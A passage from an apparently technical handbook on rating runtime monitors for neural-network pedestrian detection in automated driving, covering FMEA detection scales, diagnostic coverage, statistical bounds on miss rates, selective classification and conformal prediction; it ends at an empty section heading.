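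Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, and its network misses a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. Hard braking stops the car in about 14 metres, so the brakes must act within the first 26 metres, or about 1.9 seconds. If the team defines the hazardous event as losing this last chance to stop, the fault-tolerant time is 1.9 seconds. A monitor that detects the miss after 0.5 seconds and applies the brakes 0.3 seconds later is fast enough. If the pedestrian steps out only 20 metres ahead, the brakes must act within about 0.4 seconds, and the same monitor is too slow.

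The second case matters because the 2020 sheet also changed the definition of the interval from the maximum time before a hazardous event to the minimum. A team therefore has to rate a monitor on the cases that leave it the least time, such as a pedestrian who steps out late, as well as on the easy ones.

The criteria at three points on the M scale show how it works:

- M = 10 means that there is no monitoring, or that monitoring and response come too late. A monitor that notices every missed pedestrian after two seconds gets a 10 in the first example above.
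- M = 5 requires that the system or the driver can respond to a detected fault within the fault-tolerant time in very many operating conditions.
- M = 1 means that monitoring is reliable. The team then uses the severity of the mitigated effect to set the action priority, a rule that Ansys has built into its FMEA software.

Detection usually leaves severity unchanged, but the rule for M = 1 is an exception. If monitoring reliably prevents a collision by stopping the car suddenly, the team may rate the severity of the sudden stop instead. A monitor that misses one pedestrian in ten doesn't qualify, because some of the people it misses will still be hit.

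### Diagnostic coverage

The handbook refers teams to the hardware part of the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 for judging how effective monitoring is. That standard defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. Coverage of 60 percent counts as low, 90 percent as medium and 99 percent as high. These levels leave 40, 10 and 1 percent of failures uncovered, which would get a D of 10, 7 and 4 on the radiotherapy scale. A simple range check on a sensor counts as low coverage because a faulty sensor can give wrong readings within the permitted range, much like a silent failure.

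*DPN* (2020) gives the example of a brake warning contact that fails dangerously at a rate of 10 fit (failures per billion hours). A monitor with 90 percent coverage leaves 1 fit undetected, while redundancy with 50 percent coverage leaves 5 fit.

The monitor can also fail, and any detectable failure that occurs after that goes undetected. The undetected rate is therefore 1 + 9p fit, where p is the probability that the monitor is out of action. *DPN* compares monitors with failure rates of 1, 10 and 10,000 fit. If the 10,000-fit monitor goes unrepaired for 10,000 hours, p approaches 10 percent by the end of that time. The undetected rate is then about 1.9 fit, and effective coverage has dropped from 90 to about 81 percent. For the 10-fit monitor, p is only about 0.01 percent, which barely changes the undetected rate.

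This method works for hardware because engineers can estimate how often each part fails and weight the failures accordingly. A network that misses a pedestrian in a picture has no broken part, and it will miss that pedestrian every time it processes the same picture. How often this happens on the road depends on where and when people drive, so engineers have no fixed failure rates for weighting coverage.

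### Two scores for one pedestrian detector

Suppose a team tests its detector on 8,000 pedestrians by day and 2,000 at night. The detector misses 80 by day, or 1 percent, and 120 at night, or 6 percent. The breakdown shows a weakness at night, even though the overall miss rate of 2 percent looks tolerable. The team adds night pictures to the training data and repeats the test with new pictures. The detector now misses 60 of 2,000 at night, or 3 percent, and still misses 1 percent by day.

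The test found a weak condition while there was time to fix it, which improves the design D rating. If the method is proven, this early pass-fail test gets a 4. But a car that meets 1,000 pedestrians at night will still miss about 30, and the test can't show which ones. Salay and colleagues add that the measured error rate is a statistical estimate, and that a system may have a different error rate over the limited number of inputs it meets in use.

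A runtime monitor can flag one of those 30 misses as it happens. Suppose it catches 90 percent of misses by day and 50 percent at night, always in time for the car to brake. On the second test set, it would catch 72 of the 80 daytime misses and 30 of the 60 nighttime misses, for a total of 102 of 140, or 73 percent. If the same system were used in a delivery van that meets half its pedestrians at night, then out of 1,000 pedestrians the detector would miss five by day and 15 at night, and the monitor would catch 12 of those 20. Coverage would drop to 60 percent with the same network and monitor, so day and night need separate rows too.

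### A monitor in the wrong column

Suppose the design worksheet has a row for pedestrians missed at night, with S = 10 and O = 3. The only planned test is new, unproven and late, so D is 8 and the action priority is high. Someone then lists the runtime monitor as a second detection control and rates it 2 because it checks every frame. Omnex tells teams to record the lowest rating when a row has several controls, so D becomes 2 and the priority drops to low.

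The team no longer has to improve the night test or justify it, although the test hasn't changed. The team also hasn't had to show that the monitor deserves its rating, because the design worksheet doesn't cover whether the car can respond in time. The mislabelled bicycle's rating of 3 also came from a runtime monitor, so in a design FMEA under the handbook, that row would stay at 10 until the team planned a test.

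An O of 3 is also generous for a new detector. The handbook reserves that rating for small changes to a known design, or for a new design that has passed its tests. A new application without test experience gets at least a 7, and at S = 10 the priority then stays high regardless of D. Misplacing the monitor on the worksheet therefore matters most in later versions of a product, when the team has brought O down and a better D can lower the priority enough to close the row.

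The monitor can still appear in the design FMEA as a component with its own failure mode, such as "does not flag a missed pedestrian". Before release, engineers can run it on pictures that the detector gets wrong and count the alarms. They rate that test under the design D in the monitor's row, and rate the monitor's performance on the road under M.

The same rule can be used in both worksheets. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting false detections by checking that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall. The check is a design control if engineers run it on the trained network before release, and a monitor if the car applies it to each detection while driving.

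### When the worksheet has one column

Many worksheets, including the hospital worksheet by Mercolli and colleagues, have only one D. Leaving a runtime monitor out of such a worksheet would also be misleading, because even an excellent monitor could never change a priority and the team would have little reason to build one. The team can reasonably enter the monitor under D if it first defines D as the chance that no control catches an error before it does harm.

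The test results then belong under occurrence. According to the 2020 sheet, occurrence can drop based on validation, and retraining after the night test halved the detector's miss rate in the dark. Lowering D for the test as well would count the same improvement twice.

The team also has to choose a scale. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* covers failures that occur in use. A 10 means nothing can detect the failure in service. The scale gives a 9 or 8 to unplanned offline inspection, a 7 or 6 to planned offline checks, a 5 or 4 to periodic online checks, and a 3 or lower to continuous automatic monitoring. Within each pair, the lower number means the control will "most likely" detect the failure, and the higher number means it will "possibly" detect it.

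The scales disagree sharply about the same control. Each row below assumes that the control listed is the only one.

| Control for missed pedestrians | Design D | M | In-service scale | Radiotherapy scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven pass-fail test, run early | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Runtime monitor that catches 90% in time | 10 | Below 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Weekly review of recordings that finds 99% | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

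The in-service scale rates the monitor too leniently. A monitor that caught only 60 percent of misses could also be described as "most likely" to detect them and be rated 2, while on the radiotherapy scale it would be rated 10. The weekly review is rated 6 even though it happens days too late to protect the pedestrian. For a network, a scale with percentages is safer, as long as the team counts only errors caught in time to prevent harm.

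The weekly review is still worth doing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring deployed systems for changes in inputs and for signs of trouble in outputs, such as more frequent human overrides. If the recordings showed that the detector was again missing 6 percent of pedestrians at night, the team would have to raise the occurrence rating and repeat its tests. It would also have to remeasure the monitor's miss rate, because the monitor might not be able to catch the new errors.

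## A 2020 proposal: rate a monitor by the share of errors it catches

A team needs a fixed way of measuring a monitor's miss rate in order to remeasure it. Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked for a self-driving-car developer and for Volkswagen, suggested one in 2020. They quote several papers that call uncertainty estimates important for safety-critical systems but don't explain how a safety engineer would use them. They propose to treat the estimate as a fault detector and measure the share of faults it detects.

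### Counting faults instead of checking probabilities

Aravantinos and Schlicht group uncertainty estimation with the runtime mechanisms that detect hardware faults, because it can catch errors but doesn't make them rarer. Such a mechanism needs a list of faults, a way to detect each one and a reaction. Whoever designs the whole car is responsible for the reaction, and the machine-learning team has to show how many of the listed faults its estimate detects.

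It is hard to show that a network's uncertainty estimate is realistic. Suppose two networks both recognise a pedestrian, and one gives an uncertainty of 0.1 and the other 0.3. Nobody can say which is closer to the true value, because that value is unknown. A statistician would repeat the experiment and look at the spread of results, but a network returns the same output each time it is given the same input. Some methods create a spread by running the network many times with random connections switched off. Aravantinos and Schlicht object that the network itself produces this variation, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is realistic.

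People can, however, label each fault as present or absent. The team can then set a threshold for each fault, run a labelled test set and count how many faults the score flags. The share of faults flagged is the diagnostic coverage. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this approach the most promising direction.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, a 2022 paper, treats yes-or-no error detection as a special case in which uncertainty takes only the values 0 and 1. A car could use the values in between, for example by slowing a little when the network is slightly unsure. That may well be the better design, but the worksheet still needs a count, because the car either did or did not slow enough to prevent the harm.

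*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious difficulty. A detector can be partly right, as when it finds only some of the people in a picture, and missing someone on the pavement is less dangerous than missing someone in the road. The finer list of faults that Aravantinos and Schlicht want would solve part of this by separating errors of up to 5 degrees in an object's direction from errors of up to 10, so that each can have its own safety requirement.

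### How far the hardware comparison goes

Borrowing diagnostic coverage from hardware needs some justification, because hardware and software fail differently. A piece of hardware can pass a test and later fail the same test, so engineers run it for a long time and measure how often it fails. If ordinary software fails on an input, it will fail every time it receives that input in the same state. Engineers should fix such a failure once they find it, so a failure rate makes little sense, and the safety standard prescribes working methods instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) still treats the two differently. It compares calculated hardware failure rates with a limit, but for one software component it specifies measures such as tests that reach every line and branch of the code.

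Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that network errors are random in a practical sense. If a pedestrian moves slightly in the picture, the network may change its answer, and no engineer can predict which movements will have this effect. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare this to hardware failures, which engineers call random because two tests that look identical differ in the state of some atoms that engineers can't track.

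This justifies talking about probabilities, as long as the team says what it is drawing at random. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the probability of misclassification per random input. They draw the input from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The network stays fixed, and only the input is random.

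The comparison fails when engineers rely on a second attempt, because a network repeats its error on the same picture, and so does an identical copy of it. A brief sensor glitch may be gone at the next reading, and two identical sensors rarely fail at the same moment.

Network errors also cluster by condition. If 10,000 cars run copies of one network, the first snow of winter could cause the same error in many of them on the same morning, whereas their cables will mostly break one at a time. The share of errors that a monitor catches therefore depends on the mix of conditions, as in the delivery van example.

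### From a test to a rating

Aravantinos and Schlicht stop at the coverage figure. Turning it into a detection rating takes several more steps, most of which can make the rating worse. The example is a network that labels the road user in each frame of a video.

The team defines the fault as a wrong output, such as a bicycle labelled as a pedestrian. Many monitors look for unusual inputs instead, but a network can label an unfamiliar picture correctly and still get a familiar one wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports that very good results at detecting unusual inputs "can give a false impression of safety".

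Next, the team fixes the threshold on data it will not use for the final count. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that benchmark studies often choose a new threshold for each test collection. A deployed system can't do that, because nobody knows what inputs it will receive next. They recommend keeping one threshold for every test. When they set a detector called ODIN to flag 5 percent of familiar pictures, it missed 4.3 percent of one unfamiliar collection and 50.9 percent of another.

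A threshold that suits one classifier can also be useless for another. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues withheld every answer with a stated probability below 0.8. They used records of network traffic and left some kinds of attack out of the training data. For logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, the rule withheld 62 percent of answers and caught 93 percent of errors. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, it withheld 0.1 percent of answers and caught 0.2 percent of errors. When they instead chose the threshold from the random forest's scores on separate validation data, the monitor caught 68 percent of errors.

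The team then runs the monitor on fresh labelled frames that are representative of actual use. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find errors from testing to estimate reliability, so a set of deliberately hard cases is unsuitable here. Suppose the network gets 500 of 10,000 frames wrong and the monitor produces these counts.

| Network's label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
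| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

The miss rate is 20 percent (100/500), and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent (950/9,500). About 30 percent of the alarms (400 of 1,350) are real.

The detection rating doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every frame would get a perfect 1. At ten frames a second, the monitor in the table raises about one false alarm a second, and a car that braked each time would be unusable. If a better network got only 50 frames wrong, the same monitor would catch 40 errors and flag 995 correct frames, so the share of alarms that are real would fall to less than 4 percent. The worksheet should therefore list the false-alarm rate beside D.

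### How many errors the test needs

A miss rate from one test is an estimate, and the true rate may be higher. If a monitor misses 100 of 500 errors, the upper bound on its miss rate at 95 percent confidence is about 23 percent. If the true rate were above that, a test with 500 errors would produce 100 or fewer misses less than one time in 20.

The arithmetic is simplest when the monitor misses nothing. If its true miss rate is q, the chance that it catches all n errors in a test is

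(1 − q)ⁿ

To show that the miss rate is at most 1 percent, the team needs 0.99ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, which first happens at n = 299. If the network gets 5 percent of inputs wrong, finding 299 errors takes about 6,000 labelled inputs. The table gives the same calculation for other ratings on the radiotherapy scale.

| D | Highest miss rate | Errors needed, none missed | Labelled inputs at a 5% error rate |
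|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 14 | 280 |
| 7 | 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 4 | 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 598 | 11,960 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 29,940 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

If the monitor misses a single error, the test needs 473 errors instead of 299. More accurate networks need larger tests because they make fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it takes about 60,000 labelled inputs to produce 299 errors. The D of 3 for the mislabelled bicycle would require a test with 598 mislabelled bicycles, and the monitor would have to catch all of them.

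These numbers hold only if the errors are independent, and errors in frames from one video are not. If each mistake lasts for 20 frames, 500 wrong frames contain only 25 separate mistakes. If the monitor misses five of those, its miss rate is still 20 percent, but the upper bound rises from 23 to about 38 percent.

Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, bound a classifier's failure probability in a different way. They assume that the classifier's scores follow a normal distribution and allow for uncertainty in its mean and spread. A monitor with a score and a threshold is also a classifier, so a team could use the method to bound its miss rate.

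A simulation with 200 test points per class gave an estimated failure probability of 2.7 percent for one class, with an upper bound of 7.3 percent. In a second run, the bound fell from 12.3 percent with 150 points to 7.9 percent with 300. The bound is cautious and failed in only about six of every million simulated cases. But it assumes that scores are normally distributed, and on real breast-cancer data, only the scores for malignant samples passed a test for normality. Counting errors directly doesn't require that assumption. The classifier in the first simulation got six of the 200 points wrong (3 percent), which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 6 percent.

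### Weighting by condition and reading off the rating

The miss rate of 20 percent applies to the mix of frames in the test. Suppose that on the road, 30 percent of the network's errors come from shifted inputs, such as foggy pictures, and that the monitor catches only half of those. The overall miss rate is then

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 14% + 15% = 29%

The weights are shares of errors, which can differ a lot from shares of driving. If a tenth of all frames were foggy, and the network got 19 percent of those and 5 percent of the others wrong, foggy frames would account for about 30 percent of the errors. A team that weighted by driving time would conclude that the monitor catches 23 percent of errors instead of 29. The team may have to collect the weights itself, since Dong and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies on testing machine-learning components that explicitly considered the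 operational profile.

An alarm that comes too late for the car to react counts as a miss. If 20 of the 400 alarms in the original test were late, the miss rate would be 24 percent. Simulation can show whether an alarm would have helped. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes studies in which researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and record which dangerous events it prevented and which interventions were unnecessary.

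If every alarm comes in time, the example gives these ratings. The last column shows ISO 26262 levels for comparison, although those levels apply to hardware failure rates.

| Miss rate used | Value | D on the radiotherapy scale | Coverage | ISO 26262 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 20% | 9 | 80% | Low |
| Upper bound on the test result | 23% | 10 | 77% | Low |
| Test result weighted for shifted inputs | 29% | 10 | 71% | Low |

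The monitor no longer rates a 9 if the team allows for either chance or fog. Even without fog, it could miss at most about 84 of the 500 errors and still rate a 9 at 95 percent confidence. The hardware level stays the same in each case because the band between 60 and 90 percent is so wide. Clear and foggy conditions need separate worksheet rows, as day and night do.

### Why AUROC doesn't determine the rating

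Jaeger and colleagues write AUROC as a sum over all thresholds, but a monitor runs at one threshold at a time. So two detectors with the same AUROC can deserve very different ratings. In this example, each detector sorts the 10,000 frames into three levels of suspicion.

| Suspicion | Detector A: wrong | Detector A: right | Detector B: wrong | Detector B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 950 | 250 | 950 |
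| Middle | 0 | 0 | 250 | 2,850 |
| Low | 100 | 8,550 | 0 | 5,700 |

Detector A, the monitor from the worked example, ranks the wrong frame as more suspicious in 72 percent of pairs and ties in 26 percent, which gives an AUROC of 0.72 + 0.13, or 0.85. Detector B does so in 75 percent of pairs and ties in 20 percent, which also gives 0.85.

If the car can tolerate false alarms on 10 percent of correct frames, the team flags only frames with high suspicion. Detector A then misses 20 percent of errors and B misses 50 percent. If the car can tolerate 40 percent, the team can also flag frames at the middle level, and B misses none of the 500 errors. The upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.6 percent, which gives a D of 4. Detector A still misses 20 percent, because its next threshold would flag every frame. Detectors with the same AUROC can therefore get a D of 4 or 10, and which one is better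 depends on how many false alarms the car can tolerate.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make a related point with nine hypothetical detectors, in three groups of equal AUROC. Some score familiar and unfamiliar pictures far apart, so a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. Others rank every picture correctly, but their scores are so close together that a small change in the threshold lets many unfamiliar pictures through.

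To separate them, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve. They plot the miss rate and the false-alarm rate against the threshold, from 0 to 1, and average the areas under the two curves, so a lower value is better. One detector with an AUROC above 0.95 came last of the nine on this measure. Because the measure covers all thresholds, it can't determine D either. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise also reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold.

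### Later measurements of coverage

Zoppi and colleagues measure the share of errors a monitor catches almost exactly as Aravantinos and Schlicht suggested, but under a different name. They also report the share of alarms that are real. In one set of tests, a decision tree checked whether each input to a random forest looked like the training data, and the system withheld the forest's answer if it didn't. Some kinds of failure appeared only in the test data. The last column applies the radiotherapy scale to their results.

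| Task | Errors without the monitor | Errors caught | Alarms that were real | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding leaks in a control system | 12.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 4 |
| Finding attacks in network traffic | 12.3% | 80.7% | 43.0% | 9 |
| Finding errors in software services | 6.3% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 10 |

The same design gets ratings of 4, 9 and 10 on the three tasks. Its success on the first may be due largely to one kind of failure, oil leaks, which were absent from the training data and made up about 12 percent of the test data. That is close to the classifier's whole error rate, so the monitor probably had little else to catch.

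Errors on photographs were harder to catch. Zoppi and colleagues rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30 percent of the pictures in one test set, and AlexNet, an older image network, got 40.8 percent of the set wrong. The strictest monitor they report for AlexNet cut wrong answers to 13.9 percent, so it caught about two-thirds of the errors and would get a 10. It also withheld many correct answers, which reduced the share of pictures with a correct answer from 59.2 to 33.7 percent.

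Guerin and colleagues extend the count to errors that are not equally dangerous. They calculate a safety gain (the hazard the monitor removes), a residual hazard (the hazard that remains), and an availability cost (the useful work the monitor prevents). In the simplest version, every missed error has a hazard of 1 and every other outcome has 0. The worked example then has a safety gain of 400/10,000, or 0.04, and a residual hazard of 0.01. These add up to 0.05, the hazard without a monitor, and dividing the safety gain by that total gives the coverage of 80 percent. If each false alarm prevents one frame of useful work, the availability cost is 0.095.

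A team can also assign a smaller hazard to missing a pedestrian on the pavement, or assign a hazard to an unnecessary emergency stop. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses these three measures, as does *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing.

Guerin and colleagues warn that the results hold only for the network and operating conditions tested. A carmaker that buys a monitor with a coverage figure from its supplier therefore has to measure coverage again with its own network, and again after retraining it.

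## Photo classification: using low confidence to find errors on familiar data

The simplest monitor to build withholds a network's answer when the network's own confidence is low. It needs no extra sensor and almost no extra computing. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on photo classifiers, using new pictures from the same collection as the training data. These are the easiest conditions for a monitor, but classifiers still make errors under them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the most accurate one gets about 9 percent of its test pictures wrong.

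### A misleading score that still helps

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the standard test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They recorded the largest softmax output for each test image and measured how well it separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Test pictures | Error rate | Mean confidence of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
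| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

Even a perfectly calibrated network makes some confident errors, so the high confidence of wrong answers is weak evidence for Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim that softmax outputs are misleading when read as probabilities. Their main result doesn't depend on that claim. Right answers had even higher confidence, so the score was useful for ranking answers. It also helped separate right from wrong answers on text, with an AUROC of 0.82 for classifying film reviews as favourable or not and 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles.

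### Answering fewer questions

To turn the ranking into a monitor, a team sets a threshold θ and lets the network answer only when its confidence is high enough. This is selective prediction. A selection function g makes the decision for each input x:

g(x) = 1 (answer) if confidence(x) ≥ θ, and 0 ("don't know") otherwise

Two numbers describe the result: the share of inputs that the network answers, which researchers call coverage, and the error rate among those answers, called selective risk. "Answer rate" is a safer name than "coverage", which could be confused with diagnostic coverage, the share of errors a monitor catches.

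In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the answer rate and the selective risk both fall as the confidence threshold rises. With no threshold, the answer rate is 100 percent and the selective risk is 10 percent. Withholding answers with confidence below 0.7 leaves 950, of which 70 are wrong, so the answer rate is 95 percent and the selective risk is 7.4 percent. Withholding answers with confidence up to 0.9 leaves 850, of which 40 are wrong, so the answer rate is 85 percent and the selective risk is 4.7 percent. Plotting selective risk against answer rate for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

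A detection rating needs the miss rate, which follows from the same figures:

miss rate = answer rate × selective risk / overall error rate

For the stricter threshold, that is 0.85 × 4.7% / 10%, or 40 percent, as before.

### A guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the threshold so that the selective risk stays below a target with high probability. They start from a finished network and a set of labelled calibration pictures that were not in its training set. The procedure sorts these pictures by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and counts the errors among the pictures above it. It then calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate. If n pictures are above the threshold and e of them are wrong, b is the solution of

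Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures from n, δ is the accepted chance that the promise fails, and k is the number of thresholds the procedure tries. With no errors, the left side becomes (1 − b)ⁿ, the formula behind the earlier count of 299 errors. The procedure lowers the threshold if b is below the target, so that the network answers more often, and raises it otherwise. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 pictures need 13 steps.

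Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001, so if they repeated the procedure with fresh calibration pictures each time, the true selective risk should exceed the target in fewer than one in 1,000 runs.

They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with an overall error rate of 6.46 percent. They used half of the 10,000 validation pictures to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures and the formula for the miss rate, with D on the radiotherapy scale.

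| Target | Answer rate | Selective risk | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 11% | 17% | 8 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 20% | 11% | 9 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 36% | 7% | 10 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 72% | 2% | 10 |

In the first row, 10,000 pictures would contain 646 errors. The network would answer 7,856 of the pictures and get about 72 wrong, so it would miss about 11 percent of the errors. The test half had only 5,000 pictures, so this estimate is based on about 36 missed errors out of 323. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 14 percent, which still supports a rating of 8.

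The guarantee is easy to misread as a measure of how well the monitor catches errors. In the last row, the error rate is below 5 percent even though the monitor let through almost three-quarters of the errors, because the network's error rate was already close to 5 percent without it. A network that gets 1 percent of pictures wrong would meet a 1 percent target with no monitor. Selective risk combines how often errors occur with how often they escape the monitor, so in a worksheet it covers parts of both O and D.

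In their best-known result, on ImageNet, the network ResNet-50 answered 59 percent of the test pictures at a target error rate of 2 percent, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. When only the top class counted, it answered 26 percent at the same target. The network gets at least 23.6 percent of all pictures wrong, because it made that many errors when it answered 96 percent of them. At the 2 percent target, the monitor let through wrong answers on only 0.4 percent of pictures. The miss rate is therefore below 2 percent, which earns a 5, but the monitor also withholds about two-thirds of the correct answers.

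However, the published bounds look too tight. For the 1 percent target on CIFAR-10, about 3,911 calibration pictures were above the threshold, and the network misclassified 31 of them. With those counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5 percent instead of the reported 0.99 percent. For the ImageNet result with five guesses, it gives about 2.3 percent instead of 2 percent. Selective risk on the test pictures stayed below the target in every reported run, but a team that wants to rely on the guarantee should recompute the bound.

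The proof also assumes that the calibration pictures and all future pictures are independent draws from the same distribution. Changes in weather and consecutive video frames both break this assumption.

### Conformal prediction and average guarantees

Conformal prediction also uses calibration data to set a threshold, but it outputs a set of labels instead of withholding an answer. Suppose a team has 99 labelled calibration pictures and wants the set to contain the right label 90 percent of the time. It records the softmax output for the correct class on each picture and finds the tenth-lowest value, say 0.15. For a new picture, the set includes every label with a softmax output of at least 0.15. In the earlier example, with 0.67 for pedestrian, 0.24 for bicycle and 0.09 for car, the set would contain pedestrian and bicycle.

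If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct-class output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10 percent chance of being among the ten lowest, in which case the set leaves out the right label. The set includes the right label the other 90 percent of the time.

A monitor can accept the network's answer only when the set contains exactly one label. It then misses an error only if the right label is absent from the set. If that happens for at most a fraction α of pictures, the miss rate is at most α divided by the network's error rate. For a network that gets 5 percent of pictures wrong, an α of 10 percent gives no guarantee, since the monitor could miss every error. An α of 0.5 percent limits the miss rate to 10 percent, which corresponds to a D of 7, but many more pictures will then get two or more labels.

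The conformal guarantee is an average over all pictures. Suppose 90 percent of pictures are taken in daytime, and the prediction set contains the right label for 94 percent of those but only 54 percent of the night pictures. The overall figure is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%, or 90 percent, as guaranteed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound also limits only the error rate over all answers, so the rate at night can be much higher. The conformal guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so the figure can be lower with an unlucky one, whereas their bound is meant to hold for all but one calibration set in 1,000.

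Calibrating separately for day and night gives each condition its own guarantee. The team needs at least 199 pictures of each for an α of 0.5 percent, and the car has to detect whether it is day or night.

### Attempts to beat the softmax score

Many researchers have proposed alternatives to using the largest softmax output as a confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues compared about a dozen of them on familiar pictures and several kinds of changed ones, and none beat softmax across the whole range. On familiar pictures, the plain softmax output, or its average over repeated runs with random connections switched off, was always best or close to it.

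ConfidNet, one of the challengers, is an add-on that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Its inventors had reported a higher AUROC than for the averaged softmax score, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But training for the random runs also made the classifier more accurate, so the averaged score let through fewer errors overall on both CIFAR collections. In FMEA terms, ConfidNet was better at detection, while the averaged score came with lower occurrence. AUROC doesn't capture this trade-off because it measures only how well each method detects its own classifier's errors. Making the classifier worse can even raise a method's AUROC, if the extra errors are easy to detect.

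Jaeger and colleagues also found that ordinary rounding made the softmax score worse at detecting errors. When one logit is far above the others, a computer rounds the top output to exactly 1, so all the pictures with that score tie. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82 percent of pictures for a vision transformer, a type of network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. Its AUROC was 0.86 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. A team should check for this rounding problem before it adopts a more elaborate monitor.

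Jaeger and colleagues ranked the methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, showed that this measure gives too much weight to the most confident errors. When a model answers only a few cases, a single error makes the selective risk very high. In a test with 20 answers ranked by confidence, an error in the most confident answer adds almost five times as much to the area as an error in the tenth.

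Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of wrong answers let through by the number of all inputs, including those the network doesn't answer. With this generalized risk, the error in first place counts less than twice as much as the one in tenth. The area under the new curve is the rate of silent failures averaged over answer rates, and it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

area = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

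Switching measures changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets, so the exact ranking in the earlier comparison is doubtful. For a worksheet, the generalized risk at the chosen threshold is more useful than the area under the curve, because dividing that risk by the overall error rate gives the miss rate.

### Which networks rank their errors well

How well low confidence reveals errors also depends on the network. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with the softmax score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 and had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03). EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than a small vision transformer, but it could not reach 95 percent accuracy however few pictures it classified. The transformer reached that level whenever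 it classified fewer than half of them.

A subset of vision transformers gave the best results. One was right on 95 percent of its answers when it answered for 80 percent of pictures, and on 99 percent when it answered for 47 percent. Wrong answers let through fell from 4 percent of all pictures to about 0.5 percent. If such a network gets 12 percent of pictures wrong overall, the miss rate falls from 33 to 4 percent and D improves from 10 to 6, but the network withholds more than half of its answers.

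Larger pretraining collections did not guarantee better ranking. Plex L, a transformer designed for reliable uncertainty and pretrained on four billion pictures, had an AUROC of 0.877, while a smaller transformer with far less pretraining reached 0.885. In eight pairs of networks that differed only in pretraining, pretraining raised AUROC by an average of only 0.0016. CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, did well on calibration, and its best version beat 96 percent of the models on that measure, but good calibration alone is not enough to catch errors.

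Distillation and temperature scaling helped more and took less computation. Distillation trains a network to imitate the outputs of another. Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking as well as the calibration. Scaling never changes the predicted label, but it can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. For example, a picture with logits 5, 4 and −5 has a top probability of 0.73, and one with logits 5, 3.4 and 3.4 has a top probability of 0.71. Dividing the logits by 0.5 raises these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.92, so the second picture ranks higher.

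All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and Galil and colleagues could not explain why some transformers did much better than others of similar design. A team therefore can't infer a newer network's miss rate from its family or size.

### Errors that stay confident

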